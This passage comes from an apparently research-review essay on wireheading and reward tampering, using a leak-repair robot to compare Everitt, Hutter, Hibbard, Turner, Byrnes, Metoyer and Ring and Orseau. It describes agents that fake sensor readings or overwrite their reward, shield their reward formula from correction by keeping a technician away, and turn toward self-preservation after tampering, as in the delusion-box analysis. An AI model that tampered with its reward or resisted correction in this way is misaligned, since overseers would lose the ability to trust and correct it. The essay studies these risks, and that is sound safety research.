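A longer path can survive, however. If the robot edits its formula today, its later self will act on the edited version, and those actions will affect the floor. A robot that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its formula, as Omohundro predicted, and will do so even when the formula is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which the designer wants diamonds delivered to a goal area, but the initial formula rewards rocks by mistake. A visit to the user corrects the mistake, and two special tiles let the agent change what it gets for rocks and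 for diamonds. They work out what three kinds of ideal agent would do:

- An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to their maximum and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that plans with its current formula, and foresees how a change would alter its later behaviour, avoids both the user and the special tiles. It gathers rocks.
- An agent that plans with its current formula, as if all its later actions would follow that formula too, neither avoids the user nor touches the special tiles. It gathers diamonds once the user has corrected it.

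In the basement, a robot of the second kind with a mistyped set point might keep the technician away from its software. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the second and third kinds depends on whether protecting the formula from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They also think common learning algorithms may produce different kinds of agent without anyone having planned it. Some variants of SARSA, a standard algorithm, may produce the second kind, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, may produce the third.

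These results require that the formula affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that each reward depend on the state of the world rather than on what the formula has become by then. For the second kind of agent, the formula must also carry no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise, an agent might edit its formula to persuade others that it will cooperate, or to learn something from the user's reaction.

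### What the current formula leaves open

Planning with the current formula doesn't stop the robot from using the bag, because the robot applies that formula, unaltered, to future reports, and the bag changes those reports. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and gets its reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The plan that earns the most reward is to fill the view with fakes and walk to the goal area.

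Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies for this kind of tampering. One is to compute the reward from the whole record of actions and observations instead of the latest report. The record shows that the robot fitted a bag, so the formula can give no reward for the dry readings that follow. They show that a suitable formula exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the job, because the formula can be written to reward the agent only while it follows that policy. They concede that this has little practical use, since a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. A useful formula would have to recognise a finished repair from the record, however the robot had done it, which is hard when the robot can tamper with the readings.

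The other remedy is Hibbard's proposal in a more general form, which they call belief-based reward. The reward formula reads the agent's belief state, the summary of past experience that it uses to predict what comes next. They list what this requires:

- **A correct reading of the belief.** One model might store 90% confidence in a dry floor as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). A formula written for the old model would then reward the robot for a wet floor.
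- **Observations that can reveal the leak.** A model that learns to predict readings has no reason to keep track of the leak if no future reading could ever depend on it.
- **Planning with the current model.** The agent must judge its future by the model it has now, and must not plan around the models it will have later. Otherwise it may want to stop anyone from updating its model.

The grid meets the observation requirement because the agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again later. A robot that glued its only water sensor into a bag would lack this advantage, though wheels slipping on wet concrete might still reveal the leak.

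### Letting the reward teach the goal

All of this assumes that a designer can write down what a good floor is. Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of reward, which lets a person control an agent just by approving or disapproving of the results. Their value reinforcement learning starts from the agent described earlier, which treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. Without restrictions, that agent acts just like a reward maximiser, so they restrict what it may do.

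The agent makes two predictions for each outcome. B is the probability of each reward it might observe, allowing for any tampering. C is the probability of each reward according to its present beliefs about the utility function. It may take an action only if, in every outcome the action could lead to,

B(reward) = C(reward) for every possible reward

The chess agent's two theories value a loss at −1 (probability 2/3) and at 1 (probability 1/3). If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, B assigns a probability of 100% to a reward of 1, while C assigns it 1/3. These predictions disagree, so the agent is not allowed to do this. Losing without tampering with the sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. A neutral position is worth 0, so the agent no longer loses on purpose.

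Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the observed reward drops out of the agent's calculation:

value = sum over outcomes and theories of (probability of the outcome × probability of the theory × utility of the outcome under that theory)

The proof works because a permitted action leaves the agent's beliefs about the utility function unchanged when averaged over the rewards the agent might see. The agent can still learn from the reward it does see. They compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where you learn from what you see inside and not from deciding to look. Tampering would be like holding up a picture of milk while looking. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find the sensor inside the agent's representation of the world, because the agent only compares two sets of probabilities.

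The constraint rests on several assumptions. B and C must agree wherever nobody has tampered with the reward, the agent must always have at least one permitted action, and sensors must go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. To make B and C agree, Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from a few states that the designer knows to be clean. In their toy program, with ten candidate utility functions and seven levels of reward, two well-chosen clean states were enough, and under most settings the agent was then permitted only states without delusion. The constraint removes the incentive to tamper but does not catch every broken sensor. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass in a neutral position, where both theories predict 0 anyway.

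The choice of candidate theories is a more serious difficulty. One candidate, which underlies Cohen and colleagues' argument, is that the judge values the observed reward itself. An agent that acted on this theory would seek out delusion. Everitt and Hutter's protection holds if the designer excludes such theories, and they suggest that it may also hold if the theories start with a low enough probability.

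Everitt and colleagues later analysed a related design that learns the intended reward function directly from what the user tells it. Under assumptions like those for the current formula, the agent's only reason to influence the user is to get better information. This influence is mostly welcome, but it could include interrogating the user by force. The designer must also specify how the user's data relate to the user's wishes. Designers usually assume that the user is roughly rational, which doesn't describe data that the agent has corrupted.

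### A model built from sensor reports

The floor planner built its model from sensor readings and has no direct access to the floor. Hibbard replies that the model also accounts for actions, so the robot discounts readings from a sensor it has covered. This reply fails if the robot has not learned what covering a sensor does. If the floor and the report always agreed during training, the model may use a single variable for both. The robot then predicts that the bag will dry the floor, so it chooses the bag even though it is scoring "the floor" as its designer intended.

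Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, concedes that his agents need an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair. This is a good reply about models that are poor in general, but it is weaker for the leak robot, whose model could be excellent on pipes, stairs and batteries and wrong only about covered sensors. That mistake might go unnoticed for months.

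His earlier paper contains a better defence, an initial training period in which the agent explores and learns its model before the real utility function takes over. A robot that has put a bag over a sensor during this period, and then rolled through the puddle underneath, has evidence that the report and the floor are separate things. Cohen and colleagues expect a similar experiment to lead their agent to pursue the report. The floor planner would still pursue the state of the floor, because its designer has already fixed that as the goal and the experiment only improves its model.

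### Finding the leak inside the model

A goal about the floor itself is hard to specify before the agent has built its model. Hibbard would give the agent a specification, such as a description or a set of images, to match against the structures in its model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, and if several things match, the specification is ambiguous. Hibbard says a designer with no prior knowledge of the environment can't write a model-based utility function.

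In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler writes that a machine that resists wireheading must judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals must accurately represent the state it is supposed to produce. He thinks the difficulty comes mostly from the need for accuracy. For example, a machine that must cool the planet might plunge its thermometers into liquid nitrogen. In the leak robot's model, the structure that best matches "leak" might be the water reading, since the two have coincided in nearly all its experience. The floor planner would then be a report planner, though nobody intended it. Everitt and Hutter add that a designer may find it very hard to write a utility function over an opaque representation, such as that of a neural network.

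A successful match may not last, either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function defined on the agent's model depends on the agent's entire history, because the model depends on that history. As the robot learns, the structure in its model that once matched "leak" may split in two or disappear.

Hibbard argues that people manage this. They learn a model of the world, attach their motives to particular things in it, such as their mothers, and keep the attachment as they learn more. He also argues that the alternatives assume knowledge too, since a designer who relies on reward already assumes that it accurately specifies what the agent should do. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing definition. Even so, many imperfect definitions would be an improvement. A robot that defined a leak as water on the floor could shut off the building's main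 valve, which is reward hacking, but it would have no reason to blind itself. It would wirehead only if the definition referred to the sensor, the stored need or something else that the robot could change without drying the floor.

### Faking the belief

An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs may try to get the reward by faking a belief. Tomasik describes animals that feel relief when they believe they are safe from predators, even if their raw sensory input hasn't changed. Such an animal could in principle get the relief by changing the belief. People sometimes do something similar when they join a cult expecting its members to persuade them.

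Tomasik replies that beliefs are hard to fake. An animal running from a predator can't convince itself that it is relaxing on a beach, because its brain has no connections that let it set its beliefs at will. The leak robot has much less protection, because its belief that the floor is dry may be a number in a file it can open, just like its stored water need.

His stronger reply is that if the robot judges each action before taking it, using its still unaltered beliefs and utility function, the plan to write "dry" into the file looks bad. The robot's current model predicts that the pipe will still be dripping and the robot will have stopped trying to mend it, and the floor planner scores this outcome at 10 or slightly more. Tomasik makes the same point about a machine that would convince its user that their family was perfectly happy. People who care about their children would refuse to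 enter it, even though they would have no complaints once inside. He also recommends separating the part of the agent that chooses actions from the part that forms beliefs.

This defence covers a robot that scores the floor by its current beliefs, but not one that maximises a reward based on its future beliefs, because that robot could overwrite those beliefs just as it could a stored sensor reading. The defence also does not prevent accidents. Tomasik acknowledges that an agent might update its beliefs badly or fail to foresee that changing its own code would corrupt its goals. He calls the whole argument speculative.

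The case for this kind of agent is mostly theoretical. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues still listed practical algorithms and tests in settings where tampering is possible as the next step. Tyler points out that the one architecture proven in practice, a neural network that learns from positive and negative feedback, looks especially vulnerable. In the two robots above, an engineer decided whether the formula used the floor or the report. An engineer can't write that choice into a network trained on relief, because what it ends up pursuing depends on its training.

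## What an agent trained on relief comes to want

Another answer to the wireheading objection is that training a robot on relief changes how it behaves but doesn't necessarily make it pursue relief.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case that agents trained with reward need not come to seek it in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defended and partly revised his argument in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). Turner thinks many people assumed trained agents would seek reward because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the number updates the agent.

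### What the update contains

REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms that Turner's argument covers, shows the idea. The policy gives each available action a probability. The robot takes one of the actions and receives a reward, and the algorithm then changes the policy:

change = learning rate × reward × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

The robot never has to observe the reward. It only sets the size of a change to the habits that came before it.

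The algorithm responds only to relief the robot has already had. For example, a robot at a puddle might choose between the wrench and the bag, at first picking each half the time. A single adjustable number sets the odds, and the learning rate is 1. A repair that brings 0.53 in relief raises the chance of the wrench from 50% to about 57%, and a second repair raises it to 62%. The bag would have brought 0.64, but this affects neither update because the robot hasn't used the bag. If the robot now uses it once, the chance of the wrench falls to 52%.

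In the 2022 essay's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is dealing with trash and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens whatever in the robot finds and grabs trash. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training, but by then it has made many decisions about trash and none aimed at the button.

Training that selects for the most reward does not necessarily favour agents that seek reward. The essay points out that it selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If relief came only when the joint was tight, a robot that pursued relief and a robot that pursued tight joints would score the same, so training could produce either one. Similarly, evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but few animals care about that.

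In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx describes the underlying puzzle as a conflict between two requirements for reward, that it supply a simple update signal and that it be what the agent tries to achieve. Turner treats reward only as an update signal.

Turner's essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly and don't build a model to plan with. It doesn't cover the report planner, which searches explicitly for the plan with the lowest predicted tension. It also doesn't cover best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum discussion of Turner's claim, reasonably counts best-of-n sampling as optimising for reward.

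### The odds of finding a tamper by accident

If only experienced relief counts, a great deal depends on whether the robot ever tries the tamper. Take an agent that chooses at random among 7 actions for an episode of 640 steps. If one of the actions is a tamper, the agent hits it 640 / 7 times, or about 91 times an episode. If tampering takes a particular sequence of five actions, the chance of completing it from any given start is

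1 / 7⁵ = 1 / 16,807

The sequence has room to start at 636 of the 640 steps, so the agent completes it about once in 26 episodes.

| What the tamper requires | Chance at each start | Average uses per episode |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 in 7 | 91 |
| Five actions in order | 1 in 16,807 | 0.038 (once in 26 episodes) |
| Ten actions in order | 1 in 282 million | 0.000002 (once in about 450,000 episodes) |

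An agent acting at random would still use the five-action tamper often, about once in 26 episodes. In a training run of a million steps, it would use that tamper about 59 times and the single-action tamper about 143,000 times. But a learning agent soon stops acting at random. If training on repairs has cut the chance of each of the five actions to 1%, the agent completes the sequence about once in 16 million episodes, whereas it would still take a single action with a 1% chance six times an episode.

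An agent's ordinary work can also make it more likely to discover how to fake a sensor report. A robot that already bags wet sensors to carry them upstairs performs most of the steps as part of its job, and may need only one unusual action to discover the rest.

Theorems guaranteeing that a learner will find the best policy usually assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation. The 2022 essay objects that a real agent exploring this way would soon destroy itself, so the guarantee doesn't show that a real agent will discover wireheading. This objection holds for tampering that is dangerous or takes many steps, but it hardly applies to an agent like Metoyer's, which can tamper in a single action that it would almost certainly stumble on.

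### A model, a set of valuations and a later correction

An agent that can imagine the bag doesn't have to stumble on it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the brain, describes such agents in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (RL is short for reinforcement learning). In the basement, his account works as follows:

1. **The robot learns a world model.** From experience it comes to predict what its actions will do, using concepts such as joint, puddle and reading.
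2. **It learns valuations.** Each concept acquires a value according to the rewards that have come with it. Byrnes calls these valuations desires.
3. **It plans.** It imagines what a plan would bring about, scores the imagined outcome with the valuations it has at that moment, and carries out the plan with the best score.
4. **The reward arrives.** The robot can learn about the reward function only by seeing what it pays. It can't ask what an imagined outcome would earn.
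5. **An algorithm corrects the valuations.** If the robot valued an outcome at 10 and the reward was −5, the algorithm lowers the value of whatever the robot had in mind at the time.

Byrnes compares the algorithm in step 5 to a simple-minded demon that edits an agent's desires without understanding them. The algorithm follows crude rules of thumb, so the desires can be inconsistent. The agent may find the same plan attractive or unattractive depending on how it thinks about the plan.

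Like the floor planner, this robot judges plans by its current standard. But the robot's standard came from training on relief rather than from someone writing it down, and that training will keep revising it.

The robot's world model may therefore predict, correctly, that bagging the sensor would greatly reduce tension, but the robot won't want to do it if its valuations attach to dry floors and tight joints. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes applies the point to an agent that gets its reward when a person presses a button. Telling the agent about the button isn't enough to make it want the button pressed. It needs a few "hits" first, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them rather than by learning that they exist.

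### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes distinguishes two desires such an agent might acquire. An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things equal. An agent with a strong one wants only more reward, so it would accept any damage to the basement to get it. If hedonism is a fair human parallel, which he isn't sure about, nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

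He expects something similar in artificial agents because the correcting algorithm spreads credit across whatever the agent is thinking about. When an unexpected reward arrives, the agent will sometimes be thinking about the reward itself, which will then gain some value. At other times it will be thinking about food, a friend or a leaking pipe, and those will gain value too. The strong drive would appear only if the reward received all the credit.

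Timing also makes an agent less likely to want the reward signal itself. If credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before the reward, the signal comes too late to get much. Byrnes adds an effect he calls "finders keepers". Once some concept predicts the reward well, the reward is no longer a surprise, so the algorithm has nothing to correct and concepts learned later gain no credit. A child learns that candy is good long before learning about the brain signals it causes, and learning about the signals doesn't make the child want them.

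The order in which the robot learns concepts can change how much it values each one. Suppose it predicts relief by adding up the values of the concepts it has in mind, and the algorithm divides any prediction error equally among them. Every value starts at 0, and each repair brings relief of 0.53. If the robot at first knows only about joints, the value of a tight joint climbs to 0.53. When it later discovers that its software stores a tension number, there is no error left to divide, so the value of a low number stays at 0. If the robot knows about both from the start, each value climbs to half of 0.53, or about 0.27.

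The second robot has a weak wireheading drive. It values overwriting the number at 0.27 and a repair, which tightens the joint and lowers the number as well, at 0.53. It will overwrite the number only if that saves more than 0.27 in effort. (Real networks don't keep tidy lists of values, so the figures show a tendency and nothing more.)

Byrnes's reasons against tampering apply more strongly to some kinds than to others. Timing makes the robot unlikely to value the relief signal, but the sensor report comes just before the relief every time. In his discussion of the reward button, he argues that credit will easily go to a noticeable event that reliably comes just before the reward, such as a dry reading. He also suggests, tentatively, that learning may favour simple functions of the senses over abstract concepts when both predict the reward, which would again favour the reading over the pipe.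 So a robot of this kind might have no interest in its reward memory and still be willing to put a bag over its sensor.

### Wanting a tamper that the agent has never tried

Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began pursuing it early in training. He assumed that the agent would not yet know what reward was at that stage. This assumption fails for language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts. Thoughts about reward can occur early, and training can strengthen them. In the small calculation, these models resemble the robot that knew about the number from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

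Varied training could make the drive stronger. The 2022 essay concedes that every task might reinforce thoughts about reward, while only the task itself reinforces what the agent learns about it. Suppose the robot knows about the tension number from the start and practises ten kinds of repair, each bringing 0.53. The number gets part of the credit for all ten. Under the same rule for dividing errors, the number's learned value settles at ten elevenths of 0.53, about 0.48, which leaves only 0.05 for a tight joint or any other single repair.

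Herd, Read and colleagues made a related argument earlier, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018). They imagine an implant that would keep a person in ecstasy and switch itself off whenever the person needed to eat. A person would refuse the implant if they judged it by its effect on their present goals, but accept it if they added up future rewards. They think people fall somewhere in between, because people come to value very abstract things, including "doing rewarding new things". Someone who has enjoyed many new pleasures can expect to enjoy the implant too, and so can want it without having tried it.

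The robot's training best explains how it could go from knowing that the bag will lower tension to wanting to use it. If its desires cover only pipes and floors, that prediction gives it no reason to use the bag. But if years of varied work have taught it to value "a new way to bring tension down", the same prediction makes the bag attractive. Herd and colleagues think a designer could prevent this in principle by making the agent evaluate every important action with a full model and fixed goals, but they warn that doing so may be too difficult or too slow in practice.

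Training with an algorithm that never plans can also produce an agent that pursues reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum discussion, gives an example with two levers, only one of which pays. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the payoff moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. A recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, can instead be trained while the payoff keeps moving. Even after training stops, it switches levers after about five failures, because it has learned a procedure for finding whichever one pays.

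The example refutes any claim that model-free training can produce only fixed habits. It is weaker evidence about wireheading, because in that world the reward and the report of it always come together, so the network never has to choose between them. According to the same answer, a one-line rule for switching after enough failures could replace the network. A leak robot that receives its relief as an input might learn a similar rule and, after bagging the sensor by chance a few times, keep doing so without further training, though it would still have to bag the sensor a first time.

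According to another answer in that discussion, a smarter planning agent will pursue future reward more accurately. People do this badly, on this view, because they roughly add up whichever outcomes come vividly to mind. The argument works for agents that choose by estimated future reward and estimate it well. But Byrnes's agent chooses by its learned valuations, and greater intelligence wouldn't by itself bring those into line with the reward.

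### What one success can do

The two sides largely agree about an agent that has already tampered and is still learning. Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to plan skilfully for more presses of the reward button after only a few, just as someone might book a table and work out a new bus route to a restaurant after one good meal there. The agent wouldn't need the millions of trials that a game-playing program might.

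The rule for dividing errors leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a robot both mends joints and overwrites its tension number, and each action brings 0.53 of relief. Overwriting leaves the joint loose, so the rule has to credit the whole 0.53 to the low number, which leaves no credit for the mended joint.

| What the robot has been through | Value of a tight joint | Value of a low number |
|---|---|---|
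| Learned about joints first | 0.53 | 0 |
| Knew about both from the start | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Knew about both and practised ten kinds of repair | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Has often repaired and often tampered | 0 | 0.53 |

Every robot in the table moves towards the last row if it keeps tampering, repairing and learning. Even a weak drive can therefore be a risk, because it may be enough to make the robot try tampering once when doing so takes little effort, and the success then strengthens the drive. The robot that learned about joints first is safer only because it has no reason to make the first attempt, though it could still make one by accident.

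Freezing the robot's network before it starts work would stop this kind of learning, although a network with a memory could still adapt, as the one with the levers did. Commenters on Turner's 2025 essay disagree about how much protection this offers, since future systems may keep learning on the job. They also disagree about how likely an agent is to make the first attempt. One finds it natural that an AI would come to care about literal reward through exploration, and suspects that people refuse drugs mainly because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime. Another thinks an agent in a well-built training system would rarely get the chance to overwrite its reward.

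### Testing an agent that knows about the bag

The accounts predict different behavior when an agent knows of a tamper that it has never used. An experimenter could train the robot in basements with no bags, then let it learn from manuals or from watching another robot that a covered sensor reads dry. Before offering it a bag, she would check that it correctly predicts the reading. If relief has become its goal, it should use the bag at the first good opportunity, but if it wants dry floors, it should pick up the wrench even though it knows the bag would work on the sensor.

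An ordinary repair would be hard to interpret, because mending the joint also brings relief. Turner proposes a clearer test, in which the agent can either get the reward without doing the task or do the task without reward. In the basement, the robot could bag the sensor and leave the leak, or mend the joint while the sensor is stuck at wet. The robot that learned about joints first would mend the joint, because it values that at 0.53 and a low number at zero. The robot that knew about both from the start would have no preference, and the one with ten kinds of practice would bag the sensor.

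Turner has made a prediction about such choices, and would accept that he was wrong if a published result showed a system choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would have to tamper with the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard training without instructions to maximise reward. A second prediction covers the possibility that a language model is merely imitating stories about AIs that crave reward. One way to rule that out would be to repeat the result with a model whose training data contained nothing about AI.

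A model's written reasons won't settle what it wants. As Turner notes, a model that mentions getting a higher reward may mean only that it wants to do well, or may want the reward for the sake of something else. A robot's refusal to tamper can also mislead. If the robot expects the technician to find the bag and reset its software, it may leave the sensor alone only to protect its future relief, so the experimenter has to make sure tampering carries no later penalty. She also has to record the robot's first choice, because if it is still learning, using the bag once may change what it wants.

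## Drives that can be satisfied, and what a satisfied agent does

Even if training leaves the robot caring only about its tension number, it may gain little from the bag, because tension cannot fall below zero. Once tension reaches zero, whether by a repair or a fake, the robot has nothing left to reduce and should rest, so cheating may also do less harm afterwards.

### Agents that drive errors to zero

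*The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series of blog posts by Slime Mold Time Mold on the psychology of motivation, makes the broadest case for agents whose drives can be satisfied. The instalment on AI contrasts reward maximisers, which always try to get more reward, with "cybernetic" agents, which track several error signals, such as hunger and cold, and act to bring each one to zero.

Slime Mold Time Mold give three reasons to distrust maximisers. First, designers rarely specify the goal they have in mind. For example, a program that had to design fast-moving creatures made them very tall, so that they picked up speed by falling over. Second, a goal that an agent learns from approval and disapproval may be one that nobody intended or checked. Third, and most serious in their view, no amount of reward is ever enough for a maximiser.

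They illustrate the difference with an AI that delivers packages for the United States Postal Service. If it earns a reward for each delivery, it has a reason to deliver as many packages as possible, under the loosest definitions of "deliver" and "package". If it has to minimise delivery time instead, it might stage a coup to stop anyone from sending packages, but it would become inactive once no packages were moving. The second AI also cheats, and the argument is only that its cheating ends. A commenter on the post questions even this, asking why the AI wouldn't seize as much matter as it could to make sure nobody ever sent a package again.

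In a reply to the series, Byrnes says that maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative, so it makes no difference which word a designer uses. It could matter, however, whether the error has a lowest value that the agent can reach. For example, an agent can finish putting three paperclips in a bin but can't finish making as much money as possible. Byrnes accepts this distinction but expects it to give limited protection, because a designer who wants a goal that can be completed may accidentally produce one that can't, and other people will deliberately build agents with open-ended goals.

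Slime Mold Time Mold draw their evidence from animals, which they believe all work by reducing errors, and from devices such as thermostats and cruise control. They admit that control systems can overreact, oscillate or give up. Byrnes objects that these devices solve an easier kind of problem, where the best value is somewhere in the middle, like the right amount of stock for a warehouse. People also want AI that can earn a billion dollars, which takes creative planning. The leak robot has to hold the floor at a set point, as a thermostat would, but it also has to plan how to find and mend the leak, and a robot that can plan can also think of using the bag instead.

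### Too much as well as too little

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle bounded goals. The agent eats, drinks and, in some versions, collects coins. It gets a reading of how much food and water its body holds, and it loses points if either amount falls below a lower threshold or rises above an upper one. An agent that never stops eating therefore loses points on the food goal itself. Pihlakas argues that bounded goals lower the stakes and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

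Giving the agent several needs is also meant to restrain it, because plenty of food does not make up for a lack of water. Gold and silver coins have no natural limit, so the scoring can give diminishing returns for each, which makes having some of both better than having a lot of one. Pihlakas lists "laziness" as a desirable trait, since an agent that stops when its task is done should cause fewer side effects.

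Pihlakas expects this scoring to make specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, impossible in these worlds. That is plausible for gaming that relies on accumulating too much of something. But the environment calculates the penalties from what the body actually holds, so the claim doesn't extend to an agent that can edit the reports. An upper threshold would catch a crude fake. If the leak robot overwrote its battery reading with the largest number its memory could hold, the reading would be far above its set point and tension would rise sharply, but a robot that knew the set point would write that value instead.

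Having several needs makes faking harder only if the robot can't fake them all at once, and Metoyer's agent can. Some needs still resist faking because the agent must meet them to keep running. A robot that fakes a full battery reading will stop when the battery is empty.

### Why relief cannot pile up

The relief design gives this reply a precise form. It rewards each fall in tension and charges for each rise, so over four steps

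total relief = (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) + (D₃ − D₄) = D₀ − D₄

Total relief equals the starting tension minus the final tension, because the tensions in between cancel, however many steps there are. The final tension can't be negative, so total relief can't exceed the starting tension.

Take a joint that keeps working loose. The water need starts at 0.5, so tension starts at 0.25.

1. **The joint drips.** The need rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and tension from 0.25 to 0.64. Relief is −0.39.
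2. **The robot tightens the joint.** The need falls to 0.2 and tension to 0.04. Relief is 0.60.
3. **The joint works loose.** The need rises to 0.7 and tension to 0.49. Relief is −0.45.
4. **The robot tightens it again.** The need falls to 0.1 and tension to 0.01. Relief is 0.48.

The two repairs add 1.08 and the two leaks subtract 0.84, for a total of 0.24, which equals the starting tension of 0.25 minus the final 0.01. If the need rose to 0.7 and fell back to 0.1 a hundred more times, the total would still be 0.24.

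If the robot bags the sensor at step 4 instead of tightening the joint, the need drops to 0 and the total rises to 0.25, so the fake earns 0.01 more than the repair. Metoyer proves more generally that the limit on total relief is the same whether or not an agent can reset its needs, because a reset sets tension to zero, which the formula already allows. His agent starts with three needs at 0.5 and can never collect more than 0.75 of relief in an episode. Discounting doesn't raise the limit either.

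### Where the cap gives way

The cap depends on the penalty for rises. If the software rewarded falls and ignored rises, the four steps above would earn 1.08, and every further leak and repair would add another 0.48. The robot could also keep taking the bag off and putting it back on without touching the joint, earning 0.64 each time if the bare sensor showed a need of 0.8.

Metoyer trained agents on a reward of this kind, with a fixed bonus for each event and no penalty for undoing it. In all 20 training runs, the agents exploited the bonus by triggering it repeatedly. They picked up objects about 297 times per episode and collected about 77 in bonuses, roughly a hundred times the reward they could have received from relief.

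Slime Mold Time Mold give a related warning about agents that control a rate of change. If a greenhouse AI has to double the number of plants every week, one plant must become about 4.5 quadrillion within a year. A robot that had to produce a steady amount of relief every hour would have a similar fault, since it would need new leaks once the floor was dry. If increases in tension count against it, an agent that maximises total relief avoids this problem, because the total depends only on the starting and ending levels of tension.

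Even if rises in tension are penalized, the cap covers only tampering that feeds false values into the tension formula. It does not limit a robot that writes a large number directly into the place where the learning algorithm reads its reward, or one that changes the stored previous tension to 100 just before the software subtracts the new one. The cap also applies to only one episode at a time. Metoyer's software resets each need to 0.5 at the start of an episode without penalizing the rise, so an agent that planned across episodes could expect another 0.75 each time.

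The level design, which subtracts the current tension at every reading, also has a best possible total of zero, but it leaves much more to gain from faking early. Suppose tension starts at 0.64 and the shift has ten readings. A repair takes effect after three readings, and the bag works before the first. The effort penalty is 0.10 for the repair and 0.05 for the bag. A finished repair also earns a bonus of 1, which the robot cannot fake.

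| Plan | Total under the relief design | Total under the level design |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the leak | 0 | −6.40 |
| Repair the joint | 1.54 | −1.02 |
| Bag the sensor | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Bag the sensor, then repair the joint | 1.49 | 0.85 |

Under the relief design, bagging the sensor before a repair only wastes effort. Under the level design, it avoids three readings of 0.64, which total 1.92, and a slower repair would increase that total. A robot with the level design would even choose bagging the sensor alone over making the repair with the sensor uncovered.

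The bonus is essential because without it, the relief design gives 0.54 for the repair and 0.59 for the bag, so the robot fakes the reading to save a little effort. The cap limits the reward for honest work as much as the reward for cheating. An agent with little to gain from tampering may therefore have equally little to gain from its job, and a small difference in effort can decide between them.

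The robot's choice also depends on how much it discounts the future. The bag brings the same relief three readings earlier, which is worth about 0.02 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.17 when γ is 0.9. The effort penalty for using the bag is 0.05, so the robot leaves the sensor uncovered when γ is 0.99 but covers it first when γ is 0.9.

These differences are compatible with Keramati and Gutkin's proof that the two designs favour the same policy, because the proof concerns agents for which only tension counts. With discounting, the relief design multiplies the running penalty for tension by (1 − γ) but leaves effort and bonuses at full size. A designer may also prefer relief because agents learn better from it. Yoshida (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several reward definitions from earlier studies and found that the difference in drive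 performed best. The comparison didn't address whether agents would fake a drop in drive.

### Staying switched on

Slime Mold Time Mold compare a satisfied agent to a person relaxing on a beach in Tahiti. If the leak robot put a bag over its sensor and then did nothing, the only damage would be a wet basement. Ring and Orseau concluded that a reward-seeking agent would be much less restful if it had a delusion box, a device that lets it choose what it observes.

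For this result they also allow the environment to change the agent's code. In the special case they analyse, only two programs are possible: the original agent, and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. The original agent can fake its reward while still seeing true information about the world. The argument runs as follows:

1. As long as the original program runs, it sets the box to show a reward of 1, the highest possible.
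2. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0.
3. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its code is intact.
4. A survival agent, by definition, scores 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise. The two agents have the same scores, so the same behaviour is best for both.

Once the agent fakes its sensor reports, good and bad outcomes differ only in whether the agent continues to exist. The argument applies to an ideal agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up the same way.

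A survival agent isn't necessarily aggressive. Ring and Orseau show that in some environments it stops exploring. Once it has enough evidence that an action leads to the temporary deletion of its code, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed. They are less sure about the goal-seeking agent, which can't watch for danger while it uses the box. It might first try to reach a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

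The survival result doesn't automatically carry over to an agent that reduces tension. Ring and Orseau's agent gains 1 for every step it remains intact, while a satisfied robot under the level design scores 0 for every hour it remains on. If the counting ends when someone switches the robot off, it also scores 0 from then on, so it loses nothing. A robot with a leak that it could neither mend nor hide by faking the sensor report would have a reason to stop. If the leak's penalty were 0.64 an hour, letting the battery run out would avoid a total penalty of 6.4 over ten hours.

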